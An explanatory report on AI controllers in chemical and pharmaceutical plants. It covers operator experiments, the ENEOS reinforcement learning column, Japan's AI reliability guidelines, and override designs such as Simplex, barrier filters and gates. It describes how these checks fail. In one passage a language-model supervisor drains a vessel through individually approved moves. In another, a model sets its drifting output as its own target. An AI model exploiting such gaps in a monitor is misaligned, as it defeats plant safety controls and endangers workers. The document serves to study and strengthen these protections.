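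In the two tank faults, participants with the AI reacted sooner and cleared the low-pressure alarm sooner, and the evidence for this was strong (p < 0.001). They also saw fewer alarms. But the AI made no significant difference to the error rate in any of the three scenarios, and in the flood it had little effect except on how many alarms people acknowledged. Alarm prioritisation, a much older technique, did reduce errors in the flood. The evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.034), and the researchers ran about 30 tests comparing those two groups, so one or two could have come out significant by chance.

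Here, computer help was most useful in the easier scenarios, although Bainbridge had cited cockpit studies suggesting that it is most useful when people are busiest. Abbas and colleagues, using data from 47 participants in the same series of experiments, thought people in the alarm flood struggled to concentrate on the recommendation.

The two analyses appear to disagree about whether the AI helped overall. Amazu and colleagues found that people performed better with it in both tank faults, while Abbas and colleagues scored overall performance higher without it. Abbas and colleagues compared averages on a chart, after averaging each person's results across all the scenarios. This would mix any benefit in the easy faults with difficulties in the flood, so the separate results for each fault are more informative.

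Participants with the AI also knew less about what the plant was doing. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) interrupted 48 people during the scenarios with questions about the state of the process, and those with AI support scored significantly lower. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness after each scenario, so people with the AI may not have realised how much they were missing. Eye-tracking data in the paper by Abbas and colleagues are consistent with the lower scores, because people with the AI looked mostly at its suggestion and less at the procedure.

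The evidence on workload is mixed. Mietkiewicz and colleagues summarised their 2024 results as showing a lower workload, but the overall score on their workload questionnaire was about the same in both groups, and only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues later analysed data from 41 participants in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (2025). People who used the AI had smaller pupils, which the researchers took as a sign of lower mental load, but pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. Smaller pupils could also mean that people were less engaged, and pupil size does little to distinguish this from an easier task.

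These experiments show what happens when the AI's advice is good. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's proposed settings as optimal and measured each participant's departure from them as an error. They did not test whether an operator would notice a bad recommendation, which plant managers need to know before counting that operator as a protection layer against the AI. The drop in awareness is a reason to doubt that operators would notice, since it is hard to recognise a wrong setting without knowing the state of the process.

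### When most alarms are false

People become complacent when automation seems to need no checking. Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem, distrust, and simple arithmetic shows that even a good detector can easily produce them.

Suppose an AI detector checks a process every ten minutes, and a fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 involve a fault and 99,900 do not:

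true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 1,998) ≈ 0.047

The operator gets three alarms a day, and roughly one a week is real. If he dismissed every alarm without looking, he would be right 95% of the time, and he would learn this after a few weeks on the job.

Silence from the same detector is much more reliable than an alarm. The detector stays silent in 97,903 of the 100,000 checks, and only one of those silences hides a fault. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt alarms and rely on silence. But doubting alarms makes him slow to respond to the weekly real one. Relying on silence leaves him exposed if the detector or its sensor breaks, because silence then gives no information about faults.

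Making the detector more sensitive barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if it caught all 100 faults, only about one alarm in 21 would be real, because nearly all the alarms come from the 99,900 checks where nothing is wrong. Reducing false alarms helps far more, even if the detector then misses some faults. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2% gives 90 true alarms and about 200 false ones, so nearly one in three is real. If the operator investigates half the alarms from the first detector and all of those from the second, the operator catches about 50 of the 100 faults with the first and 90 with the second, even though the first detector is more sensitive.

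Another option is to sound the alarm only when two detectors agree. If both have the original error rates and err independently, this leaves about 98 true alarms and 40 false ones, so about seven in ten alarms are real. But if either detector breaks down, the alarm cannot sound. And if both were trained on the same records, they may well raise the same false alarms, which would cancel much of the benefit.

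### Remedies for poor monitoring

Of the proposed remedies, limiting alarms has the best support from the formaldehyde experiments, even allowing for their modest statistics. It is also cheap and does not require more willpower from operators. However, plants must decide which alarms to demote, and a wrong decision could cause operators to miss an important one.

Periodic manual operation addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was unrealistic. A more flexible proposal is adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes as conditions do. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues suggest in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* that this may keep the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks. The 1993 experiment gives some indirect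 support, because people monitored better when the automation's failure rate changed every ten minutes, but nobody in that experiment took over by hand. A medicine maker would have to keep manual periods within the limits of its validated process, so a simulator may be more practical. People can use it to learn how the process behaves and to practise on rare faults, although it can't include faults that no one has thought of.

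Seeded faults are errors planted to test whether the supervisor catches them, such as a defective item on an inspection line. They make faults seem more common to the supervisor. In the alarm example, planting enough faults to raise the rate from one check in 1,000 to one in 100 would make about one alarm in three worth answering. Bainbridge warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it.

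Planted faults can also be used to measure the supervisor's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is at least as valuable as their first use. A supervisor must catch about 30 planted faults without a miss to show with 95% confidence that their PFD is at most 0.1. The result applies only to the kinds of fault tested, and it will underestimate the PFD of supervisors who can tell when they are being tested.

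Managers have long asked operators to log readings by hand to keep them attentive. Bainbridge doubted that this worked, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A randomised simulation with 20 anaesthetists, *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping*, partly supports her doubts. Those who kept records by hand had the same average vigilance score as those with an automatic system, 56.7%, and reported a higher workload. But individual scores varied so much that the study could easily have missed a 20-point difference between the groups.

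A company can also require the person to record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, so that the AI's mistakes don't influence the person's. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 5% of serious gaps in batch records and a person working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same gap 1% of the time. Now suppose the person sees the AI's verdict first and, reassured by it, overlooks 80% of the gaps the AI missed. The combined miss rate is then 4%, because the person catches only a fifth of the AI's misses instead of four-fifths. These figures are invented, but automation bias tends to raise the combined miss rate.

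Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had the extra work of checking the computer. That extra work would be a serious problem in a control room where operators have only minutes to act, but much less of one in batch release, where a reviewer can take an hour. Bainbridge wrote that the plant must respond automatically to failures that develop in seconds, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

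### People as a source of safety

Some researchers object to treating the human supervisor mainly as an unreliable component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes a tendency in safety engineering to see variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that this variation is indispensable, and that few of the usual remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, would work without it. Bainbridge similarly noted that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so companies expect operators to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

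Experiments are badly suited to testing this view. An experimenter has to design the fault in advance and decide what counts as the right response, which favours whatever was built to handle that fault. Events that no designer foresaw are, almost by definition, missing from the test. Accident investigations have the opposite bias, because they begin with cases where people did not prevent the accident.

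The evidence from Buncefield supports both sides. Supervisors sometimes freed the sticking gauge themselves, which kept an unreliable tank in service without an overflow. But these fixes also made it easier to tolerate a gauge that somebody should have replaced, and they didn't help on the night it stuck and nobody noticed.

Plants may already have better evidence. Amazu and colleagues point out that control systems log manual interventions, because recovery from many alarms is too varied to automate, but that companies rarely analyse these records. Before removing an operator, a manufacturer could review a year of these interventions and judge whether the automation would have coped alone in each case. This would give an estimate of how often the operator prevents harm, but it would miss cases where someone heard a faulty pump and had it fixed before there was anything to log.

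## The ENEOS Materials distillation column: a learning controller in a working plant

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. In January 2022, a reinforcement learning program from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, took over the job, and it still does it. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker that was part of JSR Corporation until April 2022. The AI sets the valves itself while people watch, unlike in the formaldehyde experiments, where it advised a person who set the controls. All the performance figures come from Yokogawa and its customer, who both benefit if the project looks successful, and their accounts include little of the underlying data.

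### Why people set the valves by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling point. Heat turns some of the liquid into vapour, which rises, and the substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top. When two substances boil at nearly the same temperature, the column has to evaporate and condense them many times, which takes a lot of heat. When Yokogawa (2022) announced the trial, it called the substances A and B. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support, identifies the product as butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber that the plant separates from other hydrocarbons.

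The operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level and the product within specification. They also wanted to use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. These goals can conflict. For example, extra waste heat can boil off liquid faster than the feed replaces it. A sudden shower can also cool the equipment and upset the balance within minutes.

Yokogawa says that PID control handles several simultaneous disturbances poorly, and that advanced process control, which includes model predictive control, has trouble with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the feed. But Yokogawa sells the AI controller, and neither company reports testing it against a freshly tuned conventional one. Still, people were adjusting valves 96 times a day, so the plant's engineers had presumably tried to automate the job. Manual control may also be fairly common. *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous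 Operations* (van der Bijl, 2023) cites expert estimates that up to 30% of process control loops run in manual mode, though van der Bijl also works for Yokogawa.

### What the controller learned

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning method, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. The controller's inputs include the feed to the column, temperatures and the amount of material produced, according to the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). The council is a joint body of Japan's industry ministry, labour ministry and fire agency. The controller's outputs are the settings that operators previously chose.

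The controller was trained on a simulator to maximise a reward rather than minimise a penalty. The reward is totalled over a run, so a setting that saves steam now but upsets the level an hour later scores badly. "Factorial" in the name refers to how the method handles many valves. Two valves with 20 positions each have 400 combinations and four have 160,000, so the method breaks the choice down valve by valve.

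The companies have described the goals of the reward but not its formula. A simple version, with invented numbers, might be

reward = −(level error)² − 0.5 × (steam used)

with a large extra penalty for product outside the specification. Suppose one pair of valve settings leaves the level 1 unit off target and uses 4 units of steam, for a reward of −3. Another leaves the level 2 units off and uses 2 units of steam, for a reward of −5. The program learns to prefer the first. If an engineer raises the weight on steam from 0.5 to 2, the rewards become −9 and −8, and the program learns to let the level wander further to save energy. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who worked on the method, says in the companies' 2023 announcement that the design of the reward is the key to reinforcement learning. It is also where a mistake would be hard to see from outside, because the controller would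 be doing exactly what its designers had asked for.

### From simulator to routine use

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built the simulator from the plant's design information, trained the controller on it, and compared the controller's choices with a year of real plant data. They checked whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they retrained it.

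Replaying old data can show that a controller would have made an odd choice, but not what would have happened next. If the controller would have opened a valve at nine o'clock but the operator closed it, the later readings show the effects of closing it. The simulator can predict the effects of opening it, but only as accurately as it represents the plant. A policy that depends on a simulated valve responding in ten seconds may work badly if the real valve takes thirty.

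For the next six months, the controller recommended settings from live data, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one decision every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500 recommendations. This trial was a much better test than replay because the column responded to the accepted settings. However, the operators' refusals kept the controller away from the situations its worst recommendations would have created. The companies' accounts don't give the share of recommendations operators refused, which would be useful evidence.

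The controller began setting the valves directly on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days. After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and continued for most of a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. By 2026, it had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Control Global's report on a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

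### Results and their baselines

The companies report that the controller made no off-specification product during the 35 days, and that quality stayed high through the longer trial. They do not say in either announcement how often the operators had made off-specification product before. If the operators rarely did, the controller matched them on quality, which is good for a new controller but not an improvement.

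In a 2023 announcement, Yokogawa reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, with a matching cut in the carbon dioxide from making the steam. A footnote limits the figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the column's total would fall by 10%. In the announcement, Yokogawa gives no tonnages and no dates for the baseline period. It also doesn't say whether the comparison allows for weather or production rate, which both affect how much heat a column needs.

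Operators no longer make the adjustments they used to make every 15 minutes. Control Global reports no manual takeovers in the 35 days, while Yokogawa's original announcement says more cautiously that "basically" no intervention was required. People still monitor the column, and the companies give no figures for staff or hours saved. The companies also say that removing manual inputs prevents human error and so improves safety. This is plausible, but they give no error or incident counts from before and after.

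The evidence is strongest for the controller's ability to handle ordinary variation. The controller coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C over the year and with daily changes in the feed, and engineers kept using the same model after modifying the plant during a shutdown.

### Years without an accident

A clean record provides much less evidence about rare failures. The IEC's minimum assumed rate for an ordinary control system is 0.00001 dangerous errors an hour. At that rate, a system would make an average of 0.0084 such errors in a 35-day (840-hour) trial, so it would have more than a 99% chance of finishing without any. A system with ten times that error rate would still have about a 92% chance.

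Longer trials discriminate better. If errors occur at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T years is

P(no errors) = e^(−rT)

The system that is ten times worse makes about 0.88 dangerous errors a year. It has a 42% chance of getting through its first year without one, but only a 3% chance of getting through four. Four years without a dangerous error would therefore be fair evidence that the controller is not that bad, and would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months. Supporting a claim of one error in 100 years would take about 300 years of error-free operation, on one column or across many similar ones.

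Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that someone notices and counts every dangerous error. If the controller outputs a bad setting and a limit blocks it, nothing happens to the column. An absence of accidents is therefore evidence about the controller and its protection layers together, and can't show which of them prevented accidents.

The assumption of a constant rate is also a simplification. A model that handles one cold January well will probably handle the next, so a fourth ordinary winter adds little evidence. The harder cases are a stuck level sensor, a sudden loss of steam, or a combination of feed and weather that the simulator never produced. Four years may include several of these or none, and the companies' accounts don't describe any.

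### The layers around the controller

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The companies list several others, in varying detail.

| Layer | What the companies describe | What their accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the AI's outputs | Rule-based limits during direct control | The limits, and what hardware enforces them |
| Control system alarms | Existing alarms stayed active | Which sensors feed them |
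| Interlocks | Existing interlocks stayed active | What triggers them, and whether they have their own sensors |
| Safety instrumented system | Yokogawa's control system can work with one | Whether this column has one |
| Operator takeover | Operators can stop the AI and return to conventional control | How often they have done so since the first trial, and how long it takes |
| Plans for AI malfunction | The companies prepared responses before the trial | What the responses are |

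The uncertainty about the safety instrumented system matters most. Yokogawa mentions such systems only in a general description of its product. Its footnote describes an interlock as a mechanism that prevents equipment from starting until certain conditions are met. This is narrower than the usual meaning in chemical plants, and such a mechanism would not protect a column that is already running. The plant may well have interlocks that shut the column down when the level is too high, but the announcement doesn't establish that it does.

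The missing details about sensors matter because a single stuck gauge could defeat several of these layers at once, as at Buncefield. Limits on the outputs wouldn't help much, because a valve setting can be within its permitted range and still be wrong for a column that is slowly filling. For this reason, researchers have developed safety filters that take the state of the process into account.

Operator takeover is a weaker fallback at this column than at most plants, where switching off an optional controller returns the process to conventional automation. Before the learning controller, a person had to adjust two valves every 15 minutes, which is why ENEOS Materials chose this column. Taking over therefore depends on a skill that fades without use, and after more than four years some operators may never have done the job for a full shift.

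### How Japan's guidelines set demands on an AI

The ministries' council also published general advice for plants like this one. Its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) assume that learned software can't be right every time, so AI, conventional systems and people should keep a plant safe together. The guidelines require less of the AI when the rest of the plant provides more protection.

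They distinguish two kinds of protection. An external safety mechanism monitors the AI's output and limits or overwrites it. The limits on the Yokkaichi controller would qualify if they were built and assessed to functional safety standards, but the companies don't say whether they were. An independent safety-related system, such as an interlock, keeps the equipment safe whatever the AI reads, calculates or does.

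The guidelines rate what is required of the AI with an AI safety level of 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels correspond to no SIL. Higher levels require more thorough work on things such as training data coverage and model stability, while level 0 requires only standard quality control. The guidelines forbid giving a learned component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher. In simpler cases, a company can look up the level based on the worst harm a wrong output could cause and the part people play in the decision.

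| Worst harm from a wrong output | AI acts directly | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of at least 100 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical care, or damage of at least 10 million yen | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
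| The same, if those at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full assessment means working out the SIL that the whole safety system needs and how much of it the AI must provide. If the AI must provide SIL 2 or higher, the company has to redesign the system.

Suppose a wrong valve setting on a column could cause 50 million yen of damage but no injuries. If the AI only gives an operator information, the level is 0.2, and an external safety mechanism lowers it by one step to 0.1. If the AI sets the valves directly, the company needs to do a full assessment. But if an independent interlock would stop the column before any significant damage, the company can use the bottom row, where the level is 0 even for an AI that acts directly. The interlock lowers the required level far more than the limits on the output do. Wrongly assuming that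 the interlock is independent would therefore be the most serious error in the analysis, although the guidelines require companies to confirm the reliability of such systems using functional safety methods.

The table treats AI errors as frequent, whatever the AI's test record, but it is less cautious about human error. It gives an AI a lower level when a person reviews its output, regardless of how many bad outputs that person would catch, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers can miss many of them.

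The council's published examples describe the Yokkaichi controller as it stood in March 2021, when operators still decided whether to use each setting. The summary requires the controller to keep its outputs within the equipment's safe operating range but doesn't give a safety level. The move to direct control put the controller in the strictest column of the table. JSR was responsible for evaluating safety during the project, but neither company's announcement includes the safety level JSR arrived at or the independent systems it relied on.

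In another example in the same summary, from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI developer Preferred Networks, the AI's output already went straight to the plant. That system uses a model trained on past plant data instead of reinforcement learning. It must indicate when the plant has moved outside the range of conditions it was trained on, a feature that the accounts of the Yokkaichi controller don't mention. An operator who gets that warning can take over before the AI makes a visible mistake, provided the warning is reliable. The summary therefore separately requires limiting how often the system treats unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

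The guidelines are not binding. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), the notice that sent the revised version to local authorities, states that it is advice. Kawai, Onodera and colleagues, in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*, have worked on adapting the guidelines' safety levels to nuclear plants. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed using the guidelines to evaluate AI safety technologies that have no field data yet. Applicants would fill in the guidelines' record form themselves, and evaluators would use the answers to check the system's reliability. Applicants who want approval have an incentive to overstate how independent their interlocks are.

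## Automatic overrides for a learning controller, tested in simulation

Japan's plant safety guidelines require less of an AI when another mechanism can limit or overwrite its output. Fixed limits on each valve, like those at the ENEOS column, ignore the state of the process. Two main override designs take that state into account. The Simplex architecture switches control to a simple backup controller while there is still time to recover. A safety filter leaves the AI in control but changes any command that would lead to an unsafe state. Researchers have applied both to learned controllers, mostly in simulation.

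### Simplex: a backup controller and a switch

A Simplex system has two controllers for the same process. The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify, as a neural network usually is. The basic controller performs worse but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively. A third program, the decision module, chooses which one runs the plant. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting such systems from intruders, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". If the basic controller and the decision module are correct, engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. The design dates from the 1990s, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that it becomes more important as more controllers use machine learning.

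The difficulty is knowing when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every limit, and recoverable if the basic controller can keep the plant within the limits from then on. Because physical systems have inertia, a plant can be within its limits but no longer recoverable.

For example, a steam-heated tank might have a limit of 90 °C. After the basic controller shuts the steam valve, the hot jacket around the tank can still add another 3 °C, so above 87 °C the tank may break the limit whichever controller is in charge. If the decision module checks once a minute and the temperature can rise by 1.5 °C between checks, the module has to switch to the basic controller at 85.5 °C. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the module may not switch until the tank is really at 89 °C, and the temperature then peaks at about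 92 °C.

A real plant has dozens of variables, so engineers have to calculate the recoverable region from a model. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching tests prepared in advance need little computation to run but are only as accurate as the safety proofs behind them. When those proofs are restrictive, the tests become conservative, and the system switches away from an AI that was doing no harm. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review, notes that these designs judge the AI by whether the backup could rescue the plant after the AI's next move, so they can override an AI that was about to ease off by itself.

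The choice of backup also matters. In an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground, the backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A chemical plant could shut down instead, but Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that this loses production and that accidents are concentrated in stopping and restarting. A conventional controller is usually a better backup if the plant has one that works. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, used a backup table instead. They calculated a region of states in which a simulated chemical reactor could be kept by control, and derived the table from that region to keep the reactor stable. They also retrained the learning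 program whenever the reactor was outside the region.

### The barrier condition

A safety filter makes smaller corrections. *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) gives the usual starting point, a function h(x) of the process state x that is positive when the plant is safely inside its limits, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For the tank, h is the margin to the limit, 90 minus the temperature.

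The filter then enforces a barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The filter lets the margin shrink no faster than α times its current size. At 85 °C the margin is 5 °C, so with α at 0.2 per minute the filter allows a rise of 1 °C a minute. At 89 °C it allows 0.2 °C a minute, and at 90 °C it allows no rise. A margin that shrinks in proportion to its size never reaches zero, so in theory the tank approaches the limit without crossing it. A smaller α makes the filter step in earlier and more gently.

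Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter applies the one closest to the AI's. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) writes this as

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the barrier condition

where u is the command the plant receives and u_AI is the one the AI chose. For many systems a computer can solve this in real time. If the AI's command already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

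To apply the rule, the filter needs a model that converts valve positions into heating rates. Suppose each percentage point of valve opening adds 0.05 °C a minute and the tank loses 1 °C a minute to its surroundings. The AI commands 60%, which would heat the tank by 2 °C a minute. At 85 °C the filter cuts this to 40%, which gives the permitted 1 °C a minute.

The thermometer now reads 83 °C while the tank is at 85 °C. The filter therefore uses a margin of 7 °C instead of 5 °C and allows a rise of 1.4 °C a minute. An error in the model can have the same effect. If the steam is hotter than the model assumes and each point of valve opening actually adds 0.06 °C, the 40% setting also heats the tank by 1.4 °C a minute. The table shows what happens if the AI keeps commanding more heat than the filter allows.

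| Error | Actual rise at 85 °C, per minute | Final temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 °C | 90 °C |
| Thermometer reads 2 °C low | 1.4 °C | 92 °C |
| Model underestimates the steam | 1.4 °C | about 90.8 °C |
| Both | about 1.9 °C | about 92.8 °C |
| Thermometer stuck at 83 °C | 1.4 °C | keeps rising |

With the thermometer that reads low, the tank passes 90 °C after about six minutes. With the one whose reading is stuck, it takes less than four minutes, and the filter shows a safe margin of 7 °C throughout.

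This simple version of h also ignores the heat stored in the jacket. Engineers can build a barrier function that accounts for it, but *Reachability Barrier Networks* calls constructing a valid one the main drawback of the approach. A predictive safety filter avoids this problem by simulating the process to find a sequence of commands that begins with the AI's and keeps the plant within every limit for a set period. If it finds one, it applies the AI's command. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that does begin such a sequence. It repeats the search at each step. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) presented this filter as an add-on for any reinforcement learning program.

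A filter does not rely on the controller, so it can also protect a plant while the controller is still learning. According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need this protection because their limits must hold at every step during training as well as afterwards.

### A filter on a simulated bioreactor

*A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bioreactor in which hamster cells continuously produce a copy of an antibody medicine. The maker must reject the product unless at least 35% of it carries a sugar pattern called G0. The best operating point is also 35%, so any disturbance that lowers this share spoils product. A controller adjusts the glucose in the feed, and a predictive filter corrects the controller.

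The researchers measured an economic loss that combines the cost of breaking the limit with the cost of operating away from the best point. The filter reduced the average loss from 1.43 to 1.06, but violations remained frequent because the filter could not predict disturbances and its model did not match the process exactly. The researchers then gave the filter a limit about 6% stricter than the real one, which ended the violations but raised the loss to 1.28.

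On these figures, the lowest-cost arrangement still broke the limit. A medicine maker may not be allowed to choose it, since regulators set the required range for G0. Wang and colleagues report that their full method, which learns the size of the margin from plant data, cut the average cost of violations by more than 60%. The comparison used an ordinary feedback controller. The improvement may not carry over to a learned controller, which might push against the limit more often or in more unusual ways.

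### Overrides on the Tennessee Eastman plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a standard simulation based on a real chemical plant, with a reactor that becomes unstable without control. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used it and a simulated paper mill to test a gate that approves or rejects an entire learned controller before it goes into service.

The gate tests the controller under combinations of sensor noise, delays and other faults, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. A second program then estimates how often the controller would fail in the operating conditions the plant has specified, and adds a safety margin calculated from about 500 other controllers. If the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%, the gate deploys the controller. If the estimate alone is above 5%, the gate rejects the controller. If neither condition holds, the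 gate abstains and a conventional controller runs the process.

Averaged over the two plants, 29.4% of the controllers that a standard learning method produced were unsafe when deployed without a gate. With the gate, the figure was 4.4%, or 5.1% on Tennessee Eastman alone, but the conventional controller had to take over in 11.4% of episodes. That fallback was a cautious form of model predictive control. A controller of the same general type failed 11.2% of the time when the researchers tested it alone, so a Simplex design that assumes a safe backup would be poorly justified here.

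The proportion of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the specified ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the latter figure to 9.2%. These plants were also simulated, and Jang and colleagues say that the guarantees apply only relative to the simulator.

Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested a different arrangement on the same process, in which a language model supervised the plant's ordinary controllers. The model could change their set points, switch on prepared protective functions or order a shutdown, but could not move a valve directly. A separate program, the validator, checked each proposal against fixed limits. For set point changes and newly activated functions, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the proposed action.

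Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each. With only the ordinary controllers, the plant tripped in 15 of the 39 runs. With Claude Sonnet-5 supervising at its high reasoning setting, the plant stayed within its limits in all 39 runs, both with the validator, which rejected only three proposals, and without it. An expert-designed controller also kept all 39 runs within limits. The model ran about 19% less reactant through the plant than that controller did, so some of its safety came from producing less.

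The validator may still be necessary, because Alhazmi tested the version without it only on the model that needed it least. The validator rejected 27 proposals from another model, GLM-5.2, and Alhazmi did not test what would have happened had they gone through. Even with no failures in 39 runs, the true failure rate could be about 7%.

Across four configurations, the validator failed to prevent a trip in 3 of 156 supervised runs. None of the three involved a command that it had rejected. In one, the model intervened during a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and drained a vessel through a series of moves that were each acceptable on their own. The validator judged each move separately, using a simulation that did not include the actual disturbance.

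### A gate that blocked the specification

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a similar weakness on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, a language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom products. A gate copied the column's state, ran the copy 30 minutes forward and checked it against nine limits. If the copy broke any limit, the gate substituted the last targets it had accepted.

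At one operating point, after a 20% increase in feed, the language model replaced the specification with the column's drifting purity as its target in 6 of 10 runs, which let the purity drift further. The gate reduced the 95th percentile of the accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, but it let the first steps of the drift through because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. Once the column had drifted far enough, the gate also blocked the model from returning to the specification, because the sudden change would have required a negative flow. Adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all 10 runs.

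Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 occurred because the specified purity and the upper limit were both 99%, so tiny overshoots counted as violations. In 221 cases the gate blocked the specified value and replaced it with the same value. At another operating point, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and the runs ended because there was no earlier target to fall back on. In some other scenarios it blocked 11 of 12 proposals, which effectively disconnected the language model, and control was as good as before or better.

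Even this test favoured the gate, because its copy of the column was the simulated column itself. Apart from future disturbances, the gate therefore had a perfect model and perfect measurements, which a gate at a real plant would not have.

### Objections to filters, and the replies

The most serious objection is that the guarantees depend on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second calculation with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the original filter works. This lets the plant recover from a violation, but only after it has happened.

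Another answer is to add a margin for the model's error, as in the bioreactor, but this can fail if the error is large. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The error margin was larger than the typical distance to the limit, and the filter's test passed almost any command. The violation rate fell only from 97.9% to 82.8%, while the robot's performance score dropped by 70%.

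Some researchers train the filter instead of deriving it from a model. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train one with a restricted mathematical structure that lets them certify the result. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, use a second neural network to correct a learned controller on a simulated polymer reactor, and report stable control during start-up and product changes. The second network may well improve control, but it deserves less credit as a protection layer because both networks learn from similar plant records.

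Some dangerous states are not measured by any sensor. For example, unreacted feed can build up in a cool reactor while the temperature looks normal, then react all at once. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) notes that predictive filters typically need the full state of the process, and proposes one that works from partial measurements. Estimation can help when the hidden quantity affects something measurable. Wang and colleagues' filter, for instance, limits the glucose the cells consume because consumption is related to G0. If the unreacted feed does not affect any reading, the plant needs another sensor or a limit on how much feed can enter.

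It may also be impossible to satisfy every limit at once. Cooling a reactor quickly might require more water than the pumps can deliver, or might push a neighbouring vessel out of its range. A filter that accepts only solutions satisfying every limit then cannot issue a command. Wang and colleagues separate physical limits, which cannot be broken, from limits that the filter may break with a penalty. This guarantees a command only if someone has already decided which limit should be broken. Process engineers should make that decision, because the size of each penalty in the software determines which limits the plant breaks.

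Finally, people are likely to switch off a filter that intervenes too often. Operators learn to distrust a detector whose alarms are mostly false, and an override that slows production for no visible reason is more annoying than an alarm. Too many interventions can also disrupt the process. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) warns that a filter can make a stable system oscillate or settle in the wrong place, and tunes the controller and the filter together to prevent this.

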